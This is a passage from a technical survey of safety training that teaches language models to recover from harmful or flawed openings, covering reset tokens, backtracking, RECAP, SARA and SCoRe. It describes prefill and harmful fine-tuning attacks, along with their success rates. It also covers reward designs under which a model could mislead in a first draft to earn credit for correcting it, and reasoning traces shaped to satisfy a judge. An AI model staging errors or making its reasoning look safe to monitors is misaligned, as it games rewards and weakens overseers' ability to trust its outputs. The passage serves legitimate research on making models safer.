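With the target text held fixed, training a model to recover from harmful openings made a very large difference. This is one of the clearest results in favour of training on more than the final answer, but it is narrow because each kind of training helped most on the test that resembled it. A model trained to recover from harmful openings still produced harmful output about a fifth to a third of the time when the harmful text came after a safe opening.

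Like recovery examples, preference training in stages can make safety training reach further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a measure of how strongly training suppresses each token averaged 9.0 between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers with this method, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, and the model resisted prefills better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead deliberately concentrates safety in one place. The model is trained to write an explicit decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision changes the reply, so a developer who relies on this method has to prevent attackers from altering it.

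### Starting again with a reset token

When a model refuses partway through a harmful answer, the user can still read what it has already written. To address this, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. If the model writes this token, the software removes everything before it from the response. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer.

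Training has two stages, and both use requests with a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. A safety classifier tries random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one that is already unsafe. Call this opening $u$ and the reset token $\rho$. The supervised stage minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\rho\, y^+ \mid x, u) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term teaches the model to reset and answer safely after an unsafe opening, and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the safe answer. The loss masks $u$.

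The second stage is DPO with two kinds of pair:

- **When to reset:** the unsafe opening, a reset and the safe answer ($u\,\rho\,y^+$) beat the full unsafe answer ($y^-$).
- **When not to:** the safe answer ($y^+$) beats its own opening followed by a reset and the unsafe answer.

Both texts in the first pair begin with $u$, which cancels in the DPO loss like any shared opening and so needs no mask.

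Zhang and colleagues trained base versions of two models, using about nine pairs of ordinary conversation for every safety pair. They trained the baselines on the same answers without resets. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts and, in brackets, the share of answers that contained a reset.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, no resets | 5.3% | 10.6% |
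| SFT with resets | 4.8% (0.2%) | 9.0% (2.4%) |
| SFT and DPO, no resets | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| SFT and DPO with resets | 1.5% (49.9%) | 6.1% (60.6%) |

(The paper's abstract gives Llama's baseline as 6.1%, which doesn't match its own results.)

Imitation alone barely helped because the model hardly ever reset. Even if every reset Llama made after SFT had replaced an unsafe answer, it would have caught only about one in 25 of its unsafe starts. Imitation did teach it to abandon bad openings that someone else had written, though not its own. When an attacker supplied the opening, the same model reset 66.7% of the time, and the attack succeeded 25.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the SFT baseline.

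SFT may have worked less well because the unsafe openings came from an existing dataset and didn't resemble what Llama writes. That can't be the only reason, since DPO worked with preference pairs that used the same answers. DPO may have done better because it directly trains the model to prefer a reset over continuing, whereas SFT only makes a reset more likely after a bad opening. Imitation has also had disappointing results in other attempts to teach self-correction.

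After DPO, the model instead reset too often. It reset on half of these prompts, though the baseline had answered only about 5% of them unsafely. Unless training had made bad openings much more common, most of the resets followed openings that were fine. In one published sample, the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. The second kind of pair may be part of the cause. Its rejected text contains a needless reset and also ends in an unsafe answer, so the model can lower the loss by avoiding the unsafe answer while still resetting needlessly. Zhang and colleagues mention a pair that would isolate the needless reset, but didn't try it.

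On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut the rate of useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed and kept safety similar. In ordinary conversations, the model rarely reset and lost almost no speed.

A model that resets gets two attempts at an answer, but that alone doesn't seem to explain its advantage. With random sampling, the Llama baseline gave unsafe answers 14.4% of the time and the reset model 2.8%. Picking the safer of two baseline answers still gave less safe results than taking a single answer from the reset model. Repeated attempts also helped attackers, though. Over ten tries per prompt, the reset model gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of prompts, compared with 66% for the baseline.

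### Undoing part of an answer

*BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to mark a harmful passage, copy it out, write a replacement and continue, so that they don't have to discard three pages of good code because of one offensive comment. Each marker includes the type of violation, so a developer can adjust how likely each type of correction is.

The researchers tested recovery by having the model continue 100 answers that start well and then turn harmful. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% with a full reset and 9% with BSAFE. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks hardly changed, and the paper concludes that backtracking does not make the model less useful.

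A better test contradicted that conclusion. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger model to compare answers to real user queries. A model trained on BSAFE's data won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The problem was the data, not the backtracking. A larger model had invented both the questions and the flawed answers, and the answers were generic and of poor quality. For the new dataset, the model in training first wrote a good answer to a realistic query, and the researchers then inserted a harmful passage into it. The correct continuation was the rest of the original answer. With this data, the win rate was 49.4%.

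The follow-up also simplified the correction. The model names the violation and writes a token meaning "go back X tokens", and the software deletes that much from what the user sees. After supervised training on 300,000 examples, the model went through reinforcement learning on its own answers, with a critic model assigning these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe answer, no backtracking | +1 |
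| Unsafe answer, no backtracking | −1 |
| Backtracked over something harmless | −0.5 |
| Backtracked over a real violation and continued well | +1 |
| Backtracked over a real violation and continued badly | −0.2 |

The third row penalises the needless corrections that the reset model often made. The fourth row is more doubtful, because a violation followed by a good correction gets the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout.

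The five models trained this way complied with harmful queries 1% to 2% of the time. The rate was 14% to 17% after the supervised stage alone, and 22% to 25% for ordinary models that went through reinforcement learning without the backtracking rewards. When harmful text was already in the middle of the answer, the supervised stage alone (3% to 6%) did about as well as the full method (3% to 7%). Reinforcement learning therefore helped most when the model wrote its own opening, much as preference training did for resets.

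In an ablation, Sel and colleagues blocked the backtracking tokens, and the success rate of harmful queries rose from 1% to 18%. The rate for the ordinary instruction-tuned model was 24%, so most of the benefit came from catching bad text after writing it rather than from writing better text in the first place. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but an agent that has deleted a tenant's complaint can't restore it by deleting tokens.

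Span-by-span correction also has trouble with the damp flat example. A critic could flag "freshly painted", and the model could go back two words. But the first draft's main fault is that it omits the damp, and an omission has no tokens to delete. Zhang and colleagues describe a related limitation of their own method, which depends on recognising a bad answer. They expect invented facts and faulty reasoning to be harder to spot than unsafe text, which tends to be obvious once written.

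### Whether recovery survives further training

Shallow safety training is easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The fine-tuning changed the first few tokens of its answers most. The model they trained to recover from harmful beginnings lost less safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe.

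They also tried protecting the opening with a fine-tuning loss that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's. After training on the harmful examples, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6% with this loss, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. After training on harmless dialogue summaries, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the model's summaries were almost as good.

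Sel and colleagues found that this defence preserved a model's refusals but not its ability to backtrack from a harmful opening. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of plain requests, but to 80.3% when the tester also supplied a harmful opening. With a different constraint, which held the model to its old behaviour wherever it would probably have started a correction, the corresponding rates were 3.3% and 7.7%. A team that checks only whether its model still refuses after fine-tuning could miss this loss. Both defences depend on the cooperation of whoever does the fine-tuning.

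### Recovering from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have more chances to go wrong before they answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first released in October 2025, Peng, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from it. The models mostly followed the reasoning they were given, and their average share of safe answers fell from 58.4% to 37.1%. Reasoning from the safest model made the weaker ones answer safely more often.

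RECAP, the paper's method, uses this weakness in training. For a harmful request, the researchers prefill the model's reasoning with unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. For a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, they prefill reasoning that leans towards refusal. The model then continues the reasoning and answers. Reward models score only the final answer, for safety if the request is harmful and for helpfulness if it isn't.

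Training uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt. Attempt $i$ has a reward $R_i$, and its weight in training is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts recover from the bad reasoning and score 1, while the other 12 follow it and score 0, each recovery gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the recoveries more probable and the failures less probable. The calculation counts only tokens after the prefill, because otherwise a successful recovery would also reinforce the flawed reasoning before it. If all 16 attempts fail, the algorithm drops the prompt, so the model can learn from recoveries only if it already produces them occasionally.

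RECAP combines trajectory training with outcome training. The bad opening is part of a trajectory, but nobody writes the correction, and the reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer. Peng and colleagues used 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 tested for over-refusal and 3,000 were mathematics problems without prefills. They trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the baselines used the same prompts and algorithm but no prefills. The scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

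| Test | 8B, no prefills | 8B, RECAP | 14B, no prefills | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| The same, with flawed reasoning supplied | 79.2% | 98.7% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 72.9% | 88.8% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests (Fortress) | 68.9% | 86.8% | 67.9% | 80.2% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 78.0% | 91.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
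| Harmless requests answered (Fortress) | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.0% | 97.6% |

Peng and colleagues report relative gains of 12.3% on harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreaks (disguised requests) and 7.8% on over-refusal, or about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Mathematics scores held steady or rose slightly.

The jailbreak results are the most interesting because those tests supply no reasoning. The test in the second row is closer to the training, and its flawed reasoning came from a smaller model in the same family as the one that supplied the training prefills. Practice at rejecting someone else's bad reasoning apparently also helped the models reject their own when a cleverly worded request led them into it. On WildJailbreak, 74.2% of the 14B model's reasoning traces included a change of mind or an explicit recognition of something unsafe, up from 43.9% in the baseline. Even after a tester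 restarted the flawed reasoning for a third time, a RECAP model answered safely 97.4% of the time, compared with 69.7% for its baseline.

Peng and colleagues then varied the prefills on the 8B model, using them only on harmful requests. Prefilling with safe reasoning did worse than no prefill, probably because the model could earn the reward by continuing it. This control showed that the benefit came from having something to correct and not just from extra text. Longer flawed prefills generally helped up to 500 words, but 700 was too many. Safety improved as the share of prefilled prompts increased but dropped at 100%, where the model never practised starting its own reasoning well.

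### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

A reward on the final answer leaves the model free to reason badly and then refuse. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* argues that models do this, and it calls any disagreement between reasoning and answer "deceptive", without implying intent. In DeepSeek's 8B Qwen3 model, reasoning and answer disagreed in 2.6% of responses to one set of harmful requests, and in 33.2% when the tester supplied flawed reasoning.

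The paper's alternative, SARA, also prefills half its training prompts, but splits the reward. For a harmful request it is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning and $k$ is the number that come before the first one to recognise the harm and act on it. Take 20 sentences of reasoning with a safety score of 0.8, and a fully safe answer. If the recognition comes in the sixth sentence, the reward is 0.8. If it never comes, $k = N$ and the reward is 0.5, however safe the answer.

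The experimenters trained models with RECAP and SARA on the same 2,000 prompts. When the 8B model was given flawed reasoning, its own reasoning was safe 57.8% of the time after RECAP and 75.1% after SARA. Its answers were safe slightly less often after SARA (97.4%) than after RECAP (99.4%). When no reasoning was supplied, the gap in safe reasoning between the two methods shrank to less than two percentage points.

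These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's. On the 14B model, RECAP raised the share of safe reasoning under attack from 32.9% to 70.9% without any reward for reasoning, and SARA reached 77.0%. A final-answer reward can greatly improve reasoning, at least in some models. SARA also had an advantage in the measurement, because the judge that checked during training whether the model recognised harm also helped to score its reasoning in the test. A model trained this way could learn to insert an early sentence that satisfies the judge. The paper cites earlier work in which optimisation pressure made reasoning traces harder to trust.

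Whether the difference matters depends on who reads the reasoning. Unsafe reasoning is itself a harmful output if users can see it. If developers use the reasoning to monitor the model, rewarding it for looking safe may make the reasoning less informative.

### Recovery and over-refusal

A model that readily abandons answers partway through will sometimes abandon a good one. Half of the reset model's answers to harmful prompts contained a reset, and in RECAP's ablations, prefilling a larger share of the harmful prompts led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Several of these papers check for side effects with mathematics and general-knowledge benchmarks, which would not detect this problem.

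RECAP trains models to recover in both directions, and its over-refusal scores beat or matched the baseline's on both models. Results in the SARA experiments were less even. On a hard set of harmless requests, the 8B model gave helpful answers 67.6% of the time before training, 67.0% after RECAP and 91.2% after SARA. The 14B model's figures were 97.8%, 99.6% and 96.8%. Both methods' rewards for harmless requests depend only on the answer, so it is unclear why SARA did so much better on the smaller model.

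The damp-flat trajectory contains a bad start of each kind. The first draft is misleading, and the first revision reads so much like a warning that no landlord would use it. A team could prefill the opening of either one and reward the model for producing something like the final listing. This is harder than the recoveries in these experiments, most of which end in a refusal, because the model has to stop misleading the tenant and still write the advert. As with edit sequences, the training should also include openings that need no correction, such as "freshly painted" for a dry flat.

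## Using the model's own drafts and rewarding improvement

Saved damp-flat trajectories record particular mistakes, and the model may make different ones after training. The model may also learn from these trajectories to write a decent first listing and then leave it alone. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) call these failures distribution shift and behaviour collapse. Their training method, SCoRe, is designed to avoid both.

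### Why recorded revisions may not teach revising

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve mathematics problems, then asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution, without telling it whether the first solution was wrong. They fine-tuned the model on its own recorded attempts in two ways. STaR keeps only the records in which a wrong answer became right. Pair-SFT builds artificial records by placing a wrong answer before a right one to the same problem. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The table shows results on 500 test problems.

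| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

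Fine-tuning hardly taught the model to fix errors. It helped mainly by making the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones. After Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples, revision didn't change the correctness of any answer, an extreme case of behaviour collapse. Drafts that need no change helped in critique-guided distillation, but here they taught the model never to revise.

To show distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues tested the Pair-SFT model throughout training on two sets of first attempts, a fixed set from the original model and its own. It got better at correcting the fixed set, even on new problems, but worse at correcting its own. On code, Pair-SFT also raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the untrained model's rose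 from 53.7% to 56.7%. After imitation, the reset model likewise abandoned bad openings that an attacker supplied but hardly ever its own.

Training on the model's own fresh drafts removes the distribution shift, but the model can still collapse into repeating its first answer. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct second attempts, both attempts improved together, the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. The reward doesn't favour revision, because on the training problems a model can get full marks either by fixing a wrong draft or by getting the draft right and repeating it.

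### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe trains the model on drafts it writes during training. The first attempt is $y_0$, the revision is $y_1$ and the correct answer is $y^*$. The value of $\hat r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The first stage rewards only the revision, and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r(y_1, y^*) - \beta_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

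$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift. Because the penalty discourages the model from improving its first attempt, it has to earn the reward by revising.

The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the revision's reward. With the versions renumbered to match, the paper gives it as

$$\hat b(y_1 \mid y_0, y^*) = \alpha\,\big(\hat r(y_1, y^*) - \hat r(y_0, y^*)\big)$$

The experiments used $\alpha = 10$. Leaving aside a small penalty for drift, the payoffs are:

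| Attempts | Reward for the draft | Reward for the revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deliberately poor first draft followed by a correct revision would earn a high total reward across the two attempts. SCoRe removes this incentive by crediting each attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong draft earns 0 and a right one earns 1, regardless of the revision. If a team instead passed a share $\gamma$ of the revision's reward back to the draft, and the revision was going to be right either way, a right draft would earn $1 + \gamma$ and a wrong one $\gamma(1 + \alpha)$. The wrong draft would earn more whenever $\gamma > 1/\alpha$, which is a tenth here.

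Honest mistakes bring less reward than staged ones. The SCoRe model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong answers, so even if the draft received the revision's whole reward, a typical wrong draft would get about 1.6 and a typical right one 1.7. Only an error that the model can already fix reliably would get 11. The results show no clear sign of staging, since first-attempt accuracy in mathematics was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

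SCoRe's main result is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction on mathematics problems. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. The results on code are better evidence that the model learned to fix errors. After training, revision raised accuracy on code from 52.4% to 64.6%, and the model fixed its answers to 15.2% of all problems, compared with 7.9% before training. In mathematics, removing the bonus lowered final accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%, a difference of 9 problems, and skipping the first stage lowered it to 61.4%, a difference of 15.

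Ordinary reinforcement learning may also have few successful corrections to reward. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way, then gave them wrong solutions to mathematics problems in Korean, a language in which the models reasoned poorly. The models corrected the solutions in only 2% to 29% of cases. The study didn't use SCoRe's bonus, so it doesn't show whether the bonus would have helped.

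### Paying for ethical improvement

Suppose a judge scores a property listing 1 if it is honest and 0 if it misleads. A misleading draft followed by an honest revision earns a total of 11, while a listing honest from the start earns 2. A model trained on those totals would learn to mislead first and correct itself afterwards.

A team could produce this by accident. Some models, such as Han and colleagues', write a draft, a critique and a revision in one pass. If the team adds SCoRe's bonus and gives the whole text one score, every token gets credit for that score, including the words "freshly painted". Sel and colleagues' reward for backtracking poses a milder risk of the same kind, since it scores a well-corrected violation as highly as an answer with no violation.

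A safer equivalent of the bonus is to give the revision a reward of $(1 + \alpha)\,\hat r(y_1, y^*)$. Once the draft exists, its score is fixed, so subtracting $\alpha\,\hat r(y_0, y^*)$ lowers the reward of every possible revision by the same amount and, on average, doesn't affect which revisions training favours. When each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, the bonus therefore acts mainly as a heavier weight on the revision. With that weight applied directly, honesty throughout would receive a total of 12, a corrected deception 11 and a spoiled honest draft 1, so a good first draft always adds to the total. Kumar and colleagues' ablations don't include this version. It still rewards a corrected deception nearly as much as honesty, so the draft needs more weight if it can do harm before the revision arrives.

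### Mistakes and corrections in pretraining

Pretraining data can also include corrections. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on program-generated maths problems whose solutions calculate one quantity at a time. They inserted mistakes at random. In each one, a sentence began to define a quantity that the solution couldn't calculate yet, then came a marker meaning "go back" and the correct step. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so data with more mistakes contained fewer problems.

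More mistakes in the training data led to better results. On one set of problems longer than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% with data that had a 50% chance of a mistake at each step. Models trained with a 20% chance went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they hadn't picked up a habit of making mistakes.

Masking the mistakes made almost no difference. With a mistake rate of one half, average accuracy was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is because the mistakes were varied. If a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, and half the training examples contain a mistake at that step, each correct option appears 25% of the time and each wrong one about 6%. A model that picks the most likely option will still be correct. Misleading listings tend to repeat the same few phrases, so a phrase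 like "freshly painted" could easily become the most likely option, and masking seems safer there.

Masking also mattered in light fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free data, with an average accuracy of 91.8%, and trained a small add-on to teach it correction. With the smallest add-on, accuracy fell to 85.2% without masking and 90.5% with it. The largest add-ons raised accuracy to only about 93%, while training all the parameters on as much text as pretraining had used raised it to 96.9%. Ye and colleagues conclude that models should learn correction during pretraining. That may be too strong for models pretrained on general text, which have probably seen some corrections already. For instance, fine-tuning on Tsui's 5,306 examples removed most of the gap between a model's ability to correct a user's errors and its ability to correct its own.

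Ye and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to detect errors. The detector was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Having the model go back and retry whenever the detector flagged an error raised accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two points. A perfect detector helped much more, so part of the difficulty was finding the mistakes.

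Real mistakes with corrections are scarce, so Ye and colleagues made false starts by copying a later step of a correct solution to an earlier point. With false starts at a rate of one in ten, average accuracy was 95.5%, close to the result with real mistakes. At a rate of one half, it dropped to 74.6%.

### Turning feedback into a better first answer

Most users want a good answer on the first try, without a critic. Critique-guided distillation trains models to give one, using a fixed dataset and a larger model's critiques. More recent methods use feedback on drafts the model writes during training.

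Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, test two such methods. In their version of self-distillation, the model drafts an answer, a critic comments, and the model revises with the comment in view. Training then changes the probability of writing the revision from the request alone, $\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$, with the weight

$$R(y_1) - b$$

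where $R(y_1)$ is the revision's score and $b$ is the average score of the first drafts. Suppose that two of eight drafts are right, and that all eight revisions are. Each revision gets a weight of 0.75. If $b$ were the average score of the revisions, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, every weight would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from feedback that worked perfectly.

The other method, feedback prediction, uses reinforcement learning on drafts and revisions, with an added loss for predicting the critic's comment. Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with comments from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows scores for first answers written without feedback.

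| Test | Before training | Rewards, one attempt | Rewards, draft and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
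| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The fairest comparison is with the model in the "draft and revision" column, because it saw comments from the same critic. On most tests, its first answers were only about as good as those of the model trained on single attempts, so seeing the comments had added little, though Binary Matrix is a large exception. Self-distillation was less effective when the comments were replaced with a statement of only whether the draft was correct. It was also less effective when the model imitated only correct revisions, which is close to final-output training and teaches the model nothing from failed revisions.

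Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, take feedback down to the level of single tokens, without asking for a revision:

1. The model attempts a programming problem several times.
2. A program runs each attempt and reports errors and failed tests. If another attempt succeeded, the feedback includes it as a sample solution.
3. The same model goes through its original attempt again with the feedback in context, and computes new probabilities for each next token.
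4. Training moves the probabilities that the model assigns without feedback towards those it assigns with feedback.

For a possible next token $w$, the training signal is

$$A_t(w) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $f$ is the feedback. Take the first damp-flat draft, with invented numbers. If feedback about the stain lowers the probability of "freshly" from 0.30 to 0.03, the signal is −2.3. After the viewing date, it might raise the probability of "One", as in "One thing to know", from 0.01 to 0.20, a signal of +3.0. The method can therefore encourage a disclosure that the draft never made, which deleting tokens can't do. But the basic loss multiplies each signal by the probability the model already gives the token, so a disclosure that it hardly ever writes gets only a weak push.

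On 131 contest problems, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards, 42.7% after supervised fine-tuning on successful answers written with feedback, and 48.8% after self-distillation. The token-level feedback in self-distillation therefore looks better than training on corrected answers, but the corrected answers came from the original model, while the source of the token-level signal improved during training. Training and testing also used the same 131 problems, with extra hidden tests at the end, so the scores don't measure how well the skill transfers to new problems.

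Adding the failed attempt to the feedback lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the model stuck too closely to that attempt. The method also depends on the model's ability to use feedback. It did worse than pass-or-fail rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage grew with model size.

The form of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared a reference solution with a critique that copied the correct steps of the student's attempt and rewrote the faulty ones. The critique raised average accuracy by 5.27 points more than the reference solution did, and by 16.11 points more than pass-or-fail rewards. It concentrated the training signal on the faulty step, whereas the reference solution discouraged almost everything the student had written. The critique is in effect a minimal revision, so the result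 supports small edits as well as written feedback. The experiment used only 282 training problems and 30 test problems, and Gensyn, the company behind it, warns that such critiques need a capable critic and cost the most of the options it tried.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a model towards a copy of itself that has seen good feedback need not improve the model. For example, suppose a model writes one good listing 50% of the time, another good listing 1% of the time and a bad one 49% of the time. With feedback, the copy writes them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time, so it produces fewer bad listings. But the first good listing loses a larger proportion of its probability than the bad one does, and the second is too rare for its increase to compensate. If each listing is treated as a single token, the initial training pushes on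 the three are about −0.095, +0.037 and +0.058, so the bad listing becomes more likely. The paper fixes this by weighting the options by the informed copy's probabilities instead of the model's own, which guarantees improvement under its assumptions.

### Revising well or not needing to

In the SCoRe experiments, a model rewarded for a single attempt got 61.8% of first answers right, slightly more than SCoRe's 60.0%. When asked to revise, it fell to 59.4%, while SCoRe rose to 64.4%. Revision takes a second call to the model, but Kumar and colleagues found it a good use of the extra computation. With 32 solutions per problem, majority voting added 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent attempts and 10.5 points when half were revisions.

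A model that has learned to skip revision may do worse on unfamiliar problems. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reasoning model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided and, separately, on 800 it had written with the solution in view. Its score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers, and to 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The aided answers were much shorter and rarely used words such as "wait" and "maybe". Performance also fell, though less sharply, when Kim and colleagues penalised such words during ordinary reinforcement learning, so losing these words probably caused part of the drop.

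Self-distillation works well where the training problems resemble the test problems. Hübotter and colleagues reported large gains on chemistry questions, but these questions come in only six main types. Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation with full solutions on a varied set of 14,000 mathematics problems cut the competition score by about 40%. The mathematics result is more worrying for training values, because values have to hold up in unfamiliar situations.

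Training on aided answers can also teach a model to make up facts in listings. Suppose a critic knows that a leaking gutter causes the damp in a flat and mentions this in the feedback. The revision names the gutter, and training teaches the model to write such a sentence from the landlord's request alone. When it describes the next flat, the model may confidently name a cause that nobody has told it about. A critic should therefore use only facts that appear in the request.

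Training can improve both first answers and revisions, as SCoRe did in mathematics. Song and colleagues' feedback-prediction model also wrote better first answers and could improve them using its own critiques, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds. How much to prioritise each ability should depend on when the harm happens. An agent that deletes a tenant's complaint needs to get the first action right, while a model that drafts a listing for review has time to revise. Revision is also the only defence when an attacker has written the opening of the model's response.

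### When a judgement replaces the checker

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and code, where a program can check the answer. Among the methods that use scores, the main exception is Song and colleagues' writing tests, which a model judged. Judgements about values are less certain, and SCoRe's bonus amplifies the effect of errors in them. With $\alpha = 10$, raising a revision's chance of passing by one percentage point adds eleven times as much expected reward as it would without the bonus, while the penalty for drifting from the original model stays the same. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to listings that end with a moral sentence, the bonus makes the incentive to add one much stronger.

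The judge also needs a standard for what counts as improvement. If it scores only honesty, the stiff notice about damp gets the whole bonus for correcting the first draft, and the friendly listing that follows gets none. A listing has to be both honest and usable, so the judge can't score it on correctness alone, as a checker can with a sum.

Self-distillation from feedback needs no score, so whoever writes the feedback sets the direction of training. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) took the feedback from messages real users sent after receiving an answer. Training on about 14,000 conversations raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on a test of open-ended answers from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. In a separate experiment, the smaller Qwen3-4B learned a simulated user's preference for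 short, casual replies. When the user began to prefer the opposite after 250 exchanges, the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

That flexibility is useful for style but can make the model less honest. If a landlord replies "Take out the bit about the damp", the method would train the model to leave it out next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards harm. They suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret feedback. For a listing, a principle could let the landlord change the tone and the order of the facts, but not hide the damp from the tenant. They haven't tested whether such a principle would hold if thousands of landlords asked for the opposite.

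## Checking what the model learned and whether the trajectory mattered

Whichever method a team chooses, a higher score for finished listings doesn't show what the model learned from the trajectories. The model may have picked up bad habits along with the good answers, or improved for reasons unrelated to revision.

### The bad draft becomes more likely

A model trained on every token of a trajectory learns to produce "freshly painted" as well as the sentence about the damp. To check for this, a team can measure how much training changed the log-probability of misleading drafts for held-out prompts, the same quantity that DPO compares between two answers. Fine-tuning on listings makes most listings more probable, so the team needs to compare this change with the change for an honest listing. If the misleading draft gains 3 and the honest one gains 9, training has favoured honesty, but if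 both gain 9, the model has learned to write listings without learning which to prefer. The team should also sample new first answers and have a judge count the misleading ones, because the exact draft can become less likely while a similar phrase such as "newly decorated" becomes more likely.

The usual remedy is to mask the draft, as recovery training does with unsafe openings.

### The model errs first in order to correct itself

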